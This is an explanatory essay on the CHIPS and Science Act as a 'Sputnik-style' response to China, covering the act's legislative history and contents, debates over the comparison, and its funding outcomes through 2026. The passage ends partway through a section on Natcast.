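# The CHIPS and Science Act as a Sputnik-Style Response to China

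## The American response to Sputnik and how the CHIPS and Science Act was passed

The CHIPS and Science Act, a United States law enacted in August 2022, pays companies to make semiconductor chips in the country and sets higher targets for federal research spending. Congress passed it partly because of chip shortages during the Covid-19 pandemic and partly in response to China, whose government was spending heavily on chips and other advanced technology. Some of the legislators who wrote it, and many commentators, have compared it to the American response to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. A "Sputnik moment" now means an event or discovery that convinces a country it has fallen behind a rival in technology and moves it to act.

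### Sputnik and what followed, 1957–1958

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Both superpowers had been openly preparing satellites for the International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month program of scientific cooperation, but many Americans had never imagined that the Soviet one would fly first, according to DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise*.

Sputnik alarmed Americans for a military reason. A country that can put a transmitter into orbit is close to being able to drop a nuclear warhead anywhere on Earth, as The Irish Times' *Will the US respond to AI rivals in the same way* points out. The Soviet Union had also launched an intercontinental ballistic missile that year, and it launched a second Sputnik within weeks of the first.

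*Sputnik Moments* (Wang, 2015) describes two camps of scientists who disagreed about how serious a setback the launch was. The physicist Edward Teller called it a defeat worse than Pearl Harbor and wanted many more nuclear weapons. More moderate scientists thought that the West was still stronger overall and that the real weakness was in American science and education. President Dwight Eisenhower sided with the moderates. About a month after the launch, he told the country on television and radio that it remained ahead in military strength, and he announced that James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would become his science adviser.

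The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) came first. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy founded it by a Pentagon directive on February 7, 1958, and it first worked on space technology, missile defense and solid rocket propellants, according to DARPA's *ARPA is born*. Eisenhower had an administrative purpose for the agency, which people now remember for the research that led to the Internet. The Army, Navy and Air Force were running rival programs, which he held partly responsible for the growing defense budget, and Wang explains that ARPA was to take the most contentious ones away from them.

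Congress then passed the law establishing NASA in July 1958, six months after the first American satellite, Explorer 1, reached orbit. Eisenhower initially wanted the space program inside the Defense Department. Killian and his colleagues talked him out of it, arguing that military control would restrict research and hinder cooperation with other countries. The new agency opened on October 1, 1958, and took over an existing body, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, whose laboratories, according to NASA, brought 8,000 employees and an annual budget of $100 million.

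Eisenhower signed the third measure, the National Defense Education Act (NDEA), on September 2, 1958. Until then Washington had played only a small part in American schooling, which states and local boards controlled. The act put more than $1 billion of federal money into science, mathematics and languages, according to The Irish Times, and attached an anti-communist loyalty pledge. After Sputnik's launch, Stewart McClure, a Senate committee clerk, had suggested promoting an education bill as a defense measure to improve its chances, and the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center records that the bill's two sponsors renamed it accordingly.

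In May 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human into orbit, President John F. Kennedy set the goal of landing on the Moon. Commentary on Sputnik sometimes mistakenly dates that goal to 1958. The Apollo program that followed coincided with the peak of federal research spending, at nearly 2% of gross domestic product in the 1960s. When President Joe Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, he pointed out that this share had since fallen by more than half.

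### The Endless Frontier Act

The research half of the 2022 law began with a conversation in the Senate gym between Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic minority leader, and Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana. Schumer told the Senate in 2022 that the two had found they wanted the same kinds of investment, and that he approached Young afterward, in 2019 (*CHIPS Act of 2022*, Congressional Record, 2022).

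Their plan centered on the National Science Foundation (NSF), the agency that pays for much of the basic research at American universities. The idea may have come from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel Congress had set up to advise it on AI and defense. The commission had proposed a "National Technology Foundation" with a similar structure, and Schumer first aired his idea at a conference it held in late 2019. But Ambrose (2021), in *Halftime for R&D Push as Senate Passes Endless Frontier Bill*, called the origin of the NSF focus opaque.

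Schumer and Young unveiled the Endless Frontier Act on May 27, 2020, together with Representatives Ro Khanna, a Democrat, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican. They named it after *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report that helped persuade Congress to create the NSF. A new technology directorate would receive $100 billion over five years, starting at $2 billion and rising to $35 billion a year, when the entire NSF budget was $8.3 billion. *Lawmakers Propose Dramatic Expansion of NSF to Boost US Technology* (Ambrose, 2020) lists the minimum shares for different uses, including 35% for university technology centers, 15% for scholarships and fellowships, and 10% for testbeds. All of the money would go to ten "key technology areas," which included artificial intelligence, semiconductors and quantum computing. NSF staff rely on outside reviewers to pick projects, but the directorate could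 also hire program managers like DARPA's, who have far more freedom to choose.

Two former heads of the NSF immediately disagreed about the plan. Arden Bement thought it was a mistake because applied technology belonged with agencies that had a specific need for it. France Córdova welcomed it and argued that basic and applied research had grown together since the NSF's founding.

After the bill failed to pass in 2020, its sponsors reintroduced it in the spring of 2021, and the Senate Commerce Committee cut the directorate's funding from $100 billion to $29 billion. The Department of Energy received $17 billion of the difference for related work at its national laboratories. Young accused the department's supporters of looking after their own states and promised to restore the money on the Senate floor. He then gave up and conceded that the laboratories did some exceptional work.

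### Chips join the package

The manufacturing half of the law has a separate origin. In June 2020 Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to subsidize chip factories, or fabs. The American share of the world's chipmaking capacity had fallen from about 36% in 1990 to about 10% in 2020, and none of the most advanced capacity was in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023). Most production had moved to East Asia, where a war over Taiwan, a trade dispute or a typhoon could interrupt it. Congress included the program in the annual defense bill enacted on January 1, 2021, but provided no money for it.

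Schumer, by then majority leader, combined the Endless Frontier Act with bills from five other committees and added $52 billion for the chip program. The resulting US Innovation and Competition Act (USICA) ran to 2,376 pages and passed the Senate 68 to 32 on June 8, 2021. All the senators who voted no were Republicans except Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who called the chip subsidies "corporate welfare".

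The House had a different view of the NSF's purpose. It wrote rival bills and passed a competing package, the America COMPETES Act, in February 2022. Negotiators from the two chambers began working on a compromise in May, but the talks had stalled by early July. Chip companies were warning that they might build in countries that already offered subsidies, so the Senate considered a much narrower bill that contained little besides money for chips. The research provisions survived only because a group of senators successfully pressed to attach the parts the negotiators had already agreed on (Ambrose and Thomas, 2022, *CHIPS and Science Act heads to Biden's desk*).

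The Senate passed the combined bill on July 27, 2022, by 64 to 33, and the House passed it the next day by 243 to 187, with 24 Republicans in favor. Biden signed it on August 9. To save time, the Senate had written its text into an unrelated House bill on Supreme Court security, so the law also contains $19 million to address threats to the court.

### What the law contains

The law combines three kinds of federal support, and they differ in how certain the money is.

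| Provision | Amount | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and loans for fabs and their suppliers (Commerce Department) | $39 billion | Appropriation |
| Chip research and development (Commerce Department) | $11 billion | Appropriation |
| Military chip research (Defense Department) | $2 billion | Appropriation |
| Cooperation with foreign governments (State Department) | $0.5 billion | Appropriation |
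| Training of chip workers (NSF) | $0.2 billion | Appropriation |
| Wireless network technology | $1.5 billion | Appropriation |
| Section 48D credit | 25% of a company's investment | Tax credit |
| Research programs at several agencies | About $200 billion | Authorization |

The first five rows make up the $52.7 billion that the law appropriates for semiconductors. Nearly three-quarters of it, $39 billion, goes to manufacturing. Companies apply to the Commerce Department, which chooses the projects, and the president must certify any award above $3 billion. Up to $6 billion of the $39 billion can cover the cost of loans and loan guarantees, enough to support up to $75 billion of lending. At least $2 billion is for older types of chips, whose shortage held up car production during the pandemic. Companies that take the money accept limits on expanding in China and may not use it to buy back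 their own shares.

Companies can claim the Section 48D tax credit without an official first selecting their project. A company that spent $10 billion on a qualifying fab and its equipment could take $2.5 billion off its taxes, and there is no cap on the total. Congress raised the rate to 35% in 2025 for property placed in service after that year, according to Leddy's *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*, but it did not change the deadline, so a project that begins construction after December 31, 2026, gets nothing. The credit's short life kept down its estimated cost. A permanent credit would probably have cost more than twice as much, according to *CBO Estimates "Chips-Plus" Bill Would Cost $79 billion*, an analysis by CRFB, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits.

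The research targets would roughly double the annual budgets of the NSF, to $18.9 billion, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, to $2.3 billion, over five years. They would also raise the budget of the Energy Department's Office of Science by nearly half, to $10.8 billion. The law includes the technology directorate that Schumer and Young had wanted, now called the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP). According to ITIF's *Three Cheers for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022* (2022), TIP receives $20 billion of the $81 billion authorized for the NSF. That is a fifth of what its sponsors first proposed. The law authorizes another $10 billion for at least twenty regional technology hubs outside the established centers.

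USICA had recommended immediately doubling the budget of DARPA, the agency created in response to Sputnik, but the final text omits this recommendation entirely.

### Authorization and appropriation

An authorization allows an agency to run a program and usually sets a target for its budget, but it provides no money. Congress has to pass an appropriation to fund the program, normally a new one every year.

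The defense bill of January 2021 authorized the Commerce Department to pay companies to build chip factories, but the department had no money for this until the CHIPS and Science Act provided it nineteen months later. That act also authorized research programs but appropriated no money for most of them.

Those involved had good reason to know that authorizing money did not guarantee its appropriation. Congress had authorized very similar increases for the NSF, NIST and the Energy Department in 2007 and 2010, but budget cuts after the 2008 recession kept the agencies from receiving the full amounts. *Congress Urged to Meet Budget Targets in CHIPS and Science Act* (Ambrose, 2022) cites an estimate from the American Association for the Advancement of Science that the agencies had received $77 billion less than if Congress had kept to the 2007 plan. Because of this history, a group of science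 organizations asked for a guaranteed $10 billion "down payment" in the 2022 law, but they did not get it. Dan Reed, who chaired the NSF's governing board, described the job ahead as turning the "poetry of authorization into the prose of appropriation".

### Why published totals differ

News reports usually call the CHIPS and Science Act a $280 billion law, while other careful sources give $52 billion, $79 billion or $270 billion. The figures differ mostly because the sources count different kinds of money.

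The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of H.R. 4346* (2022) lists $54.2 billion in appropriations for chips and wireless technology, $24.3 billion in tax revenue lost to the Section 48D credit by 2031, and about $200 billion in authorizations. The total, roughly $279 billion, is very near the headline figure, but more than two-thirds of it is money that Congress would still have to vote to spend. The office estimated that the law would add $79.3 billion to the deficit. That estimate covers the lost tax revenue and the spending that needs no further vote, including $3.1 billion for financing buildings at the national laboratories, but excludes the authorizations. The American Action Forum's *Is Congress Helping or Hurting Inflation* instead puts the increase in the deficit at about $270 billion over a decade, which is hard to reach unless Congress later funds nearly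 everything it authorized.

A second difficulty is that many of the authorized totals include money the agencies would have received anyway. The act authorizes $50.3 billion over five years for the Energy Department's Office of Science, of which only $12.9 billion is an increase (Landers, 2022). The office's budget at the time was about $7.5 billion a year, so roughly three-quarters of its share of the "new" research money just maintains its existing budget.

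## Arguments for and against the comparison with Sputnik

### Who made the comparison

Supporters of the law compared it to several episodes in American history, but only a few mentioned Sputnik by name. Todd Young did so most explicitly, in an essay for the Ripon Society, a Republican policy organization. He argued for the Endless Frontier Act by describing how Sputnik led to NASA and the Moon landing. He wrote that reaching the Moon cost $140 billion in current dollars, and that American dominance in aerospace now contributes $2.3 trillion to the economy and brings in $143 billion a year in exports.

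Mark Warner mentioned Sputnik in July 2020 while discussing 5G mobile networks. He and John Cornyn were promoting their chip bill at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, CSIS's *Online Event*, Warner said China had both the leading company, Huawei, and control of the technical standards, for the first time "I would almost argue since Sputnik". Breaking Defense (2020) reported this as a comparison to a Sputnik moment. On chips, Warner said China was "still chasing us".

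Other legislators chose different precedents. Representative Mike Gallagher wanted the federal government to invest more in technology, "just as we did at the outset of the Cold War", according to Ripon Advance's *Young, Gallagher unveil Endless Frontier Act to strengthen U.S. tech leadership*. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, cited Apollo in the Senate debate of June 8, 2021, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Endless Frontier Act* (2021). He said that spending the same share of the budget on research as in the Apollo era would mean investing $900 billion over five years, far more than the bill offered. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Democrat who managed the bill, wished the country could find another Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project.

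Schumer did not mention Sputnik in his floor speeches before the votes of June 2021 and July 2022. In both speeches he quoted Vannevar Bush, the wartime research chief whose 1945 report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, urged the government to keep supporting science in peacetime, twelve years before Sputnik. In both speeches he also listed what had followed the report, including the NSF, the Moon landing and the internet. His list included splitting the atom, which physicists had done before the war.

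The phrase "Sputnik moment" was already well worn before the CHIPS and Science Act. President Barack Obama told Congress in January 2011 that "this is our generation's Sputnik moment", as Wang recounts, and asked for more spending on biomedical research, information technology and clean energy. Congress never fully funded the research increases it had authorized a few weeks before the speech. China Daily's *Sputnik moment figment of imagination* (2021) compared the Endless Frontier Act with the National Defense Education Act and pointed out that the Senate had voted to advance the bill two days after China landed a rover on Mars.

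### A rival as a reason to spend

Legislators who dislike federal spending will sometimes accept it if they believe a rival is getting ahead. Cornyn admitted at the CSIS event that subsidizing chip factories was "a little bit uncomfortable" for people who grew up believing in free markets, but he supported it because China and other governments were already paying for theirs. The chip program had just passed the Senate as an amendment to the defense bill by 96 votes to 4, with the backing of both Schumer and Tom Cotton, a very conservative Republican. Samuel Hammond of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, called the threat of being overtaken "a great motivator" in the Washington Free Beacon's *Amid New Cold War, Congressmen Bet Big on Beating China at Science* and said that research spending had waned as the Soviet Union collapsed.

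The early history of the NSF supports him. CSIS's *Tech-Politik*, a brief based on discussions with five historians, describes how the agency began with a budget of $3.5 million in 1952, barely enough to staff its building. The chairman of the House Appropriations Committee considered its work in education a "federal takeover" of local schools. Then in 1955 the NSF published *Soviet Professional Manpower*, a detailed study of how many scientists and engineers the Soviet Union was training. Congress responded with $40 million and raised the agency's education budget eightfold. This was two years before Sputnik, which is good evidence that a rival's progress can lead to larger budgets even without a dramatic event.

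Supporters of the comparison tend to exaggerate how united the country was then and is now. Sputnik went up during a recession and a fierce argument about the size of government, and CSIS explains that Eisenhower's opponents blamed his thrift for a Soviet victory. In 2021, Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, tried to stop USICA because it would add more than $250 billion to the debt, and the Senate voted 72 to 28 to set his objection aside. Rand Paul of Kentucky then objected on the same grounds and blocked a package of 42 more amendments, more than half of them from his own party.

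David Goldston, a science policy analyst, warned scientists against this kind of nostalgia in *The Sputnik fable*, a 2008 column in Nature. Research spending was already rising before the launch, he wrote, and the increases afterward went mostly to defense and space, and more to development than to research. Basic research later grew at least as much without a crisis. The NSF expanded greatly from the 1970s and the National Institutes of Health from the 1990s, because domestic spending was growing overall and voters cared about health and jobs. Competing with a rival is therefore only one way to get money for science, though probably a fast one.

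### What private investors leave out

Young's other main argument does not depend on China. He wrote that some important technologies will not earn anything for years, which is too long for venture capital funds and for shareholders who watch quarterly results. Economists argue more generally that companies do less research than would be best for society, because a company that pays for research captures only part of the benefit when competitors and customers learn from it too. In Breaking Defense's *Sen. Young*, a March 2021 interview, Young said he sympathized with people who wanted to leave the work to the private sector but thought it "not up to shouldering this task on its own".

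This argument is strong for the research half of the law but weaker for the manufacturing half, since a company that builds a fab owns it and keeps the profits. Cornyn instead argued for subsidizing fabs because they cost more to build and run in the United States than in Asia. On that reasoning, the government is paying for a more secure location.

There is also some evidence that public money can create whole industries, including the chip industry. CSIS credits Cold War defense contracts with building Silicon Valley. The government paid for computing research and bought the products long before they could sell commercially. Spacecraft needed light, powerful transistors, which were the specialty of the Santa Clara Valley, and the defense contractor Lockheed was the valley's largest employer from the mid-1950s to the late 1980s. Later, Larry Page and others developed the original Google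 search engine as graduate students with a grant from DARPA and the NSF. But CSIS also lists other causes, such as the 1965 immigration law and California's ban on agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and there is no way to observe how the valley would have developed without the contracts.

### Did the space race pay for itself?

Young's figure of $2.3 trillion would be about a tenth of the American economy. He attributes American leadership in aerospace to NASA's success, but the country had a large aircraft industry long before NASA existed. Measuring what the space race added requires comparing places that received the money with similar places that did not.

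*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) studies the effect of NASA's spending on manufacturing growth. NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, when it was 4.4% of federal spending, and its contractors employed 376,700 people at the peak. The effect is hard to isolate because NASA was in a hurry and hired companies that were already good at the relevant engineering and might have grown anyway.

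The two economists used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space program to list the technologies that a country needs to reach space, so the list did not depend on NASA's own choices of whom to pay. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to see which industries in which counties were already working on these technologies. They compared these industries with others, before and after the space race began, using records for large urban counties from 1947 to 1992. The two groups had been growing at similar rates before NASA's money arrived.

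The industries the Moon program favored grew by 35% to 50% in employment, capital and output. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, nor did neighboring counties, and the companies that grew did not become noticeably more productive. In the American Economic Association interview *Technological spillovers* (2025), Whalley put the fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each dollar of government spending, at about 0.3. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches, gives 0.6 to 0.8 as the usual range for government spending. So as a way to stimulate the economy, the Moon program seems to have done worse than ordinary spending. The exact multiplier is somewhat uncertain, because Kantor and Whalley (2023), a draft of the same paper, estimated 1.6. Even that draft found that the program did no better than other spending.

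The study probably misses some of the benefits. It did not count NASA's spending at universities or its own research centers, or effects outside manufacturing, such as on software. A comparison between counties also cannot easily detect a benefit that reached the whole country at once, like cheaper and better chips, so the space program could have helped Silicon Valley without the effect showing up in the data. But the study is much better evidence than a figure for the size of the aerospace industry, and it does not support Young's claim that the program paid for itself many times over.

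Kantor thinks the space race's spillovers were small because its engineers mostly combined and sped up existing ideas. He would expect larger spillovers from programs that pay for fundamental science. The CHIPS and Science Act contains both kinds of program, and its subsidies for fabs are closer to the space race. Whalley advises judging such a program by how much its mission is worth. For the fabs, that means asking what the country would pay for a safer supply of chips and giving little weight to promises of wider growth.

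### No single event and no finish line

Frank Laird, a science policy scholar, made the best-known case against the comparison in "Sputnik 2.0?", published in *Issues in Science and Technology* a month after the Senate passed USICA. He argued that Sputnik was one achievement, which the United States could answer by launching its own satellite and then landing on the Moon. China's rise is a trend over decades and across many industries. No single American success would end the competition, so it is hard to know how much to spend or when to stop.

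Laird worried that researchers would suffer if the new funding did not last. The bill set spending targets for five years, which is short for research. If universities hired people with the new money and Congress then lost interest, the teams would have to break up. American science had already been through this after the 1960s, when funding flattened and too many young researchers were left competing for too few grants. Laird saw little sense in longing for the 1950s if the same decline followed.

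Even some people who wanted a new Sputnik moment conceded that there had been no single event. TechCrunch's *Can America meet its next Sputnik moment?* (2021) called for the same energy but acknowledged that no "singular, transformative" moment had yet occurred. The pandemic came closest. Ro Khanna, the bill's Democratic sponsor in the House, told ChinaTalk that shortages of masks, baby formula and chips had "jolted America" into seeing the value of manufacturing. Durbin described a Jeep factory in Belvidere, Illinois, that had repeatedly shut down for lack of chips and might lay off 1,640 people. These events were sudden, visible and easy for voters to understand, but they were supply failures rather than Chinese achievements.

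The lack of a definite goal may even help, because a rivalry with no end might support research for longer than a race that somebody wins. NASA had a clear goal, and its share of federal spending fell from 4.4% in 1966 to 1.9% in 1970, the year after the Moon landing, and to 1% or less from 1975. Goldston gives another example: the oil embargoes of the 1970s led to a surge in energy research that collapsed once oil became cheap again. Laird's objection still holds for the size of the budget, because without a definite goal Congress has no obvious way to tell whether it has spent enough.

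### Who benefits from the money

Laird's second objection was that research does not keep an industry at home. American companies did the earliest research on solar panels, and the government greatly expanded its support in the 1970s. Manufacturing moved to Europe and Asia anyway, followed by some of the important research. By 2019, American factories made only 9.8% of the solar modules available in the country.

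This is a good objection to the original Endless Frontier Act, which was almost entirely about research, but it supports the manufacturing half of the final law. Chips had followed a path similar to that of solar panels, and Schumer complained about relying on other countries for technologies "that we invented, like semiconductors". If research alone cannot keep factories in the country, the government has to pay for them or at least make them cheaper to build.

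Bernie Sanders objected to the terms of the act's subsidies. In the debate of July 27, 2022, in the Congressional Record, he agreed that the country needed more chip production and said he believed in industrial policy. But the grants and tax credits came to $76 billion for companies that, by his count, had spent nearly $250 billion buying back their own shares over the previous decade. The same industry had closed more than 780 American plants and other sites in twenty years and moved most of its production overseas. Sanders proposed an amendment requiring companies that took grants to give the government a stake in their business, stay neutral in union drives, and stop outsourcing jobs and buying back shares. Cantwell blocked it, although the Senate had unanimously accepted similar conditions for pandemic aid.

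Sanders called the law's ban on spending the grants on buybacks meaningless. His criticism was reasonable because a company can spend the grant on a factory and use the profits it saves to buy shares. The best reply is Cornyn's argument that companies could get subsidies elsewhere and that every extra condition makes an American site less attractive. It is hard to say how many conditions companies would have accepted, because Congress never tested it.

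The space race also made money for private companies. Contractors made up 90% of the people working on NASA's programs in 1965. But NASA bought rockets and spacecraft for its own use, whereas the chip companies own the fabs that the grants help them build. This makes it harder to avoid asking what taxpayers get in return than it was in the 1960s.

### Inspiration and hostility

Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, wrote in *A Bipartisan Vision for the Future of American Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that competition with China "is not inspirational to students and scholars", who want to solve problems in their own communities. Her committee's bill would have had the NSF's new directorate work on a range of social problems, including some that technology alone could not solve. After the Senate passed USICA, she said in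 a statement, which Ambrose quotes, that the bill's focus on technology went too far toward giving the NSF an "ill-fitting mission".

Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican, offers a partial reply. Lucas (2023) remembers watching the Moon landing as a nine-year-old in Oklahoma and says it helped his generation "see a future filled with new possibilities". Although the landing came out of a rivalry, Lucas recalls the astronauts on the Moon and doesn't mention the Soviet Union. A rivalry can apparently inspire children if it produces something wonderful to look at, but a chip factory is unlikely to have that effect.

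The Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, called the Senate bill "full of Cold War mentality and ideological prejudice", according to Axios' *China* (2021). Eight months later, the committee attacked the House version as an attempt to suppress China's development, according to Xinhua's *Top legislature slams US bill with negative China content* (2022). Laird thought China should take the Senate bill as a compliment, because the senators were treating China as a technological equal or better. He wrote that "it's nothing personal", because American politicians need an outside threat to justify expensive programs.

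Some of the bill's sponsors meant the comparison more seriously. Gallagher told the Washington Free Beacon that Americans should see China as a new Soviet Union and recommended Ronald Reagan's approach to the Cold War: "We win, they lose." Young told the Senate that China's lobbying against the bill showed it was good for the United States. This is poor reasoning, since a bill can be bad for both countries. Warner was more careful, directing his criticism at the Communist Party and warning against impugning Chinese Americans.

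### The missile gap

Fear of a rival can also lead a country to misjudge the rival's strength. After Sputnik, many Americans wrongly believed in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. CSIS notes that American military missile programs were more advanced than anything Sputnik had demonstrated, and that the United States could have orbited a satellite a year earlier if Eisenhower had made it a priority.

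The belief in a missile gap arose because a country that could launch a satellite could clearly build long-range missiles, and American intelligence agencies had no reliable way to count them. The agencies based their forecasts largely on what Soviet factories might be able to produce, and in the late 1950s they thought the Soviets could have as many as 500 missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged these estimates by boasting about mass production. A secret report to Eisenhower in November 1957 also warned of a coming Soviet advantage, and its conclusions soon leaked to the press. Democrats accused the president of neglecting the country's defenses, and Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

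Eisenhower doubted that the Soviet Union led in missiles. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the country since 1956 without finding large numbers of them, but the planes had covered only part of it, and he could not cite the pictures without revealing the flights. The Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960. That August, the first successful American spy satellite returned its film. Satellites could photograph far more territory than the planes had, and by September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, announced the next month that the United States was well ahead.

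Chip-making capacity is easier to measure than a hidden missile arsenal because the locations of large fabs are public, and the American share of production had really fallen. But legislators were much less careful with other figures. Cornyn said in 2020 that China planned to invest more than $1.4 trillion in semiconductors. Two years later Young gave the same figure for artificial intelligence, quantum computing, hypersonic weapons and other technologies combined, so at least one of them was wrong. Laird pointed out in Issues in Science and Technology that the United States still spent more on research than any other country, and that total American research spending, public and private, had reached 3% of gross domestic product for the first time in 2019. He wanted Congress to work out in what sense the country was behind before deciding how much to spend.

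The United States was mainly behind its own partners in chip manufacturing. Cornyn became concerned when he learned that some of the most sophisticated chips came from a single source in Taiwan, and Young told the Senate that most of the chips in American military technology came from Taiwan and South Korea. The danger from China was a war over Taiwan that would cut off the supply. That is a good reason to build fabs in the United States even if China never learns to make an advanced chip.

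## What had been funded and built by late 2026, compared with the laws of 1958

By December 2026, the CHIPS and Science Act was a little over four years old. NASA put an American into orbit in less time than that. The act has helped pay for a good deal of construction, but Congress has provided very little of the extra research money it authorized.

### The size of the programs

Comparing the programs in dollars is misleading because the American economy, before adjusting for inflation, was about fifty times larger in 2022 than in 1959. A fairer comparison divides each program's annual cost by the gross domestic product (GDP) of its time. The NDEA's $1 billion was meant to last four years, at about $250 million a year. The $52.7 billion for semiconductors covers roughly five years, at about $10.5 billion a year.

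| Program | Annual cost | GDP | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDEA, 1959 | $0.25 billion | $520 billion | 0.05% |
| NASA at its peak, 1966 | $5.9 billion | $815 billion | 0.7% |
| Semiconductor appropriations, 2022 | $10.5 billion | $26 trillion | 0.04% |

As a share of GDP, the chip program is about the size of the NDEA and one-eighteenth the size of NASA at its peak. To match NASA's peak share, Congress would have had to spend about $190 billion in 2022 alone. The table leaves out the Section 48D tax credit, which will probably cost much more than the $24.3 billion the Congressional Budget Office first estimated. Even at five times that figure, the annual total would stay below 0.1% of GDP.

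### Research budgets

The law set a target for the NSF's budget in each fiscal year from 2023 to 2027. The targets below and the appropriations through 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The 2026 appropriation comes from Widder (2026), an essay in *IMHO* by a longtime advocate for the agency.

| Fiscal year | Authorized | Appropriated | Share of target |
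|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion | 83% |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion | 58% |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion | 54% |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.75 billion | 49% |
| 2027 | $18.9 billion | Undecided | – |

Over the first four years, the NSF received about $25 billion less than the law authorized. Its budget grew only in 2023, by 12% instead of the 35% the law had aimed for, according to AIP's *FY23 Budget Outcomes*. About $1 billion of that year's money was a one-time supplement. Budget caps followed in 2024, and by 2026 the agency's budget was slightly smaller than in 2022, or about 12% smaller after inflation. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026), Widder calculates that its purchasing power has fallen to its 2006 level, although Congress has authorized four doublings of its budget since 2002.

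In January 2026, Congress rejected President Donald Trump's request to cut the NSF's 2026 budget by 57%, to $3.9 billion. For 2027, the White House has requested $3.4 billion for the agency's main research account, less than half its current level (*National Science Foundation*, 2026). *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that House appropriators support a 20% cut to the agency, while Senate appropriators support a modest increase. Temporary funding runs out on December 11. Even the Senate's figure would leave the NSF far below the $18.9 billion target.

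The NSF did much better after Sputnik. Its appropriation rose from $40 million in fiscal 1957 to $52 million in 1958 and $138 million in 1959. Some of this growth was already planned, since Eisenhower had requested $65 million for 1958 before the launch. A small budget is also easier to multiply than a large one. But the increases lasted, and the agency received $495 million in 1968 before a sharp cut the next year.

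Frank Laird estimated in Issues in Science and Technology that two 2021 proposals, Biden's budget request and USICA, could together have raised total federal research funding by 23% in one year if Congress had fully funded both. Funding had grown by 17% in the first full fiscal year after Sputnik. But in 2023 most science agencies received increases that only kept pace with inflation, according to the American Physical Society.

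Laird's percentages imply that the government spent about $150 billion on research in 2021, and the Congressional Research Service estimates $192 billion for 2025. If the two totals count the same things, spending rose 28% over four years, or about 9% after inflation. The post-Sputnik increase was nearly twice as large and took one year. The CHIPS and Science Act also can't account for all of the recent growth, because the total includes military research and other programs that the act did not cover.

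Federal research spending is now a smaller share of the economy than when Sputnik was launched. It rose from roughly 0.7% of GDP in 1953 to 1.3% in 1957, peaked at nearly 2% in the mid-1960s, and was an estimated 0.6% in 2025. Companies have more than made up the difference in total spending. Laird notes that the private sector paid for about 71% of American research by 2019, though companies are a poor substitute for the NSF in long-term work. In July 2026, the White House's senior science adviser said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

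### The TIP directorate and the regional hubs

The NSF opened the TIP directorate in March 2022, a few months before Congress wrote it into law. TIP started with small-business and commercialization programs that the NSF moved from other offices. Its budget reached about $880 million in 2023, fell to $618 million in 2024 and recovered to $901 million in 2026, compared with the law's target of $3.8 billion for that year.

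TIP's sponsors had promised that its money would come on top of existing research funding. Congress gave the NSF's main research account $7.18 billion in 2026, the same as in 2024, so one office could gain only if others lost. TIP gained $283 million, and the six older research directorates lost $860 million, or 16% of their budgets. Biology lost 27% and the social sciences 40%, although Congress had told the agency not to cut any directorate by more than 5%. Widder points out that TIP's growth accounts for only about a third of these losses. Most of the rest of the money went to cross-agency programs, administrative support and polar research.

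TIP is starting to resemble what Schumer and Young had in mind. Its new X-Labs program offers teams $10 million to $50 million a year under contracts that pay for reaching milestones, which is closer to DARPA's approach than to an ordinary NSF grant. But the NSF itself has become much weaker. The White House fired its entire governing board in April 2026, and about a third of its staff have left since January 2025. The administration's 2027 request would cut TIP by 43% and close the social sciences directorate. Widder notes that no law requires the social sciences directorate to exist, as one does for TIP, so the 2022 law has probably given TIP some protection.

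The regional technology hubs have received a small part of the $10 billion Congress authorized. Lawmakers provided nearly $500 million to launch them in 2023, about a twentieth of the total. The Commerce Department named 31 hubs that year but had enough money for large awards to only a minority of them.

TIP runs a separate program with a similar purpose, the Regional Innovation Engines. CSIS's *The NSF Is a Key National Security Pillar* describes engines for semiconductors in central Florida and for farming technology in Fargo, North Dakota. House and Senate appropriators both supported about $200 million for the program in 2026. That summer, the NSF awarded an Oregon organization $160 million over ten years for regional chip work, according to Z100 Portland's *Oregon Semiconductor Industry Boost* (2026).

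### Natcast and the National Semiconductor Technology Center

The largest new research institution has fared worst. Congress told the Commerce Department to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies, universities and the government would jointly do research too expensive or too far from a product for one company to do alone. The Biden administration gave the job to Natcast, a nonprofit created for the purpose in 2023, and awarded it $7.4 billion.

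Natcast signed up 200 companies and universities and planned three research facilities. One of them, in Albany, New York, was to receive up to $825 million for work with extreme ultraviolet light, which chipmakers use to print the finest patterns. The model was imec, a Belgian research center that began in 1984 with only government funding and by 2024 got 75% of its budget from industry.

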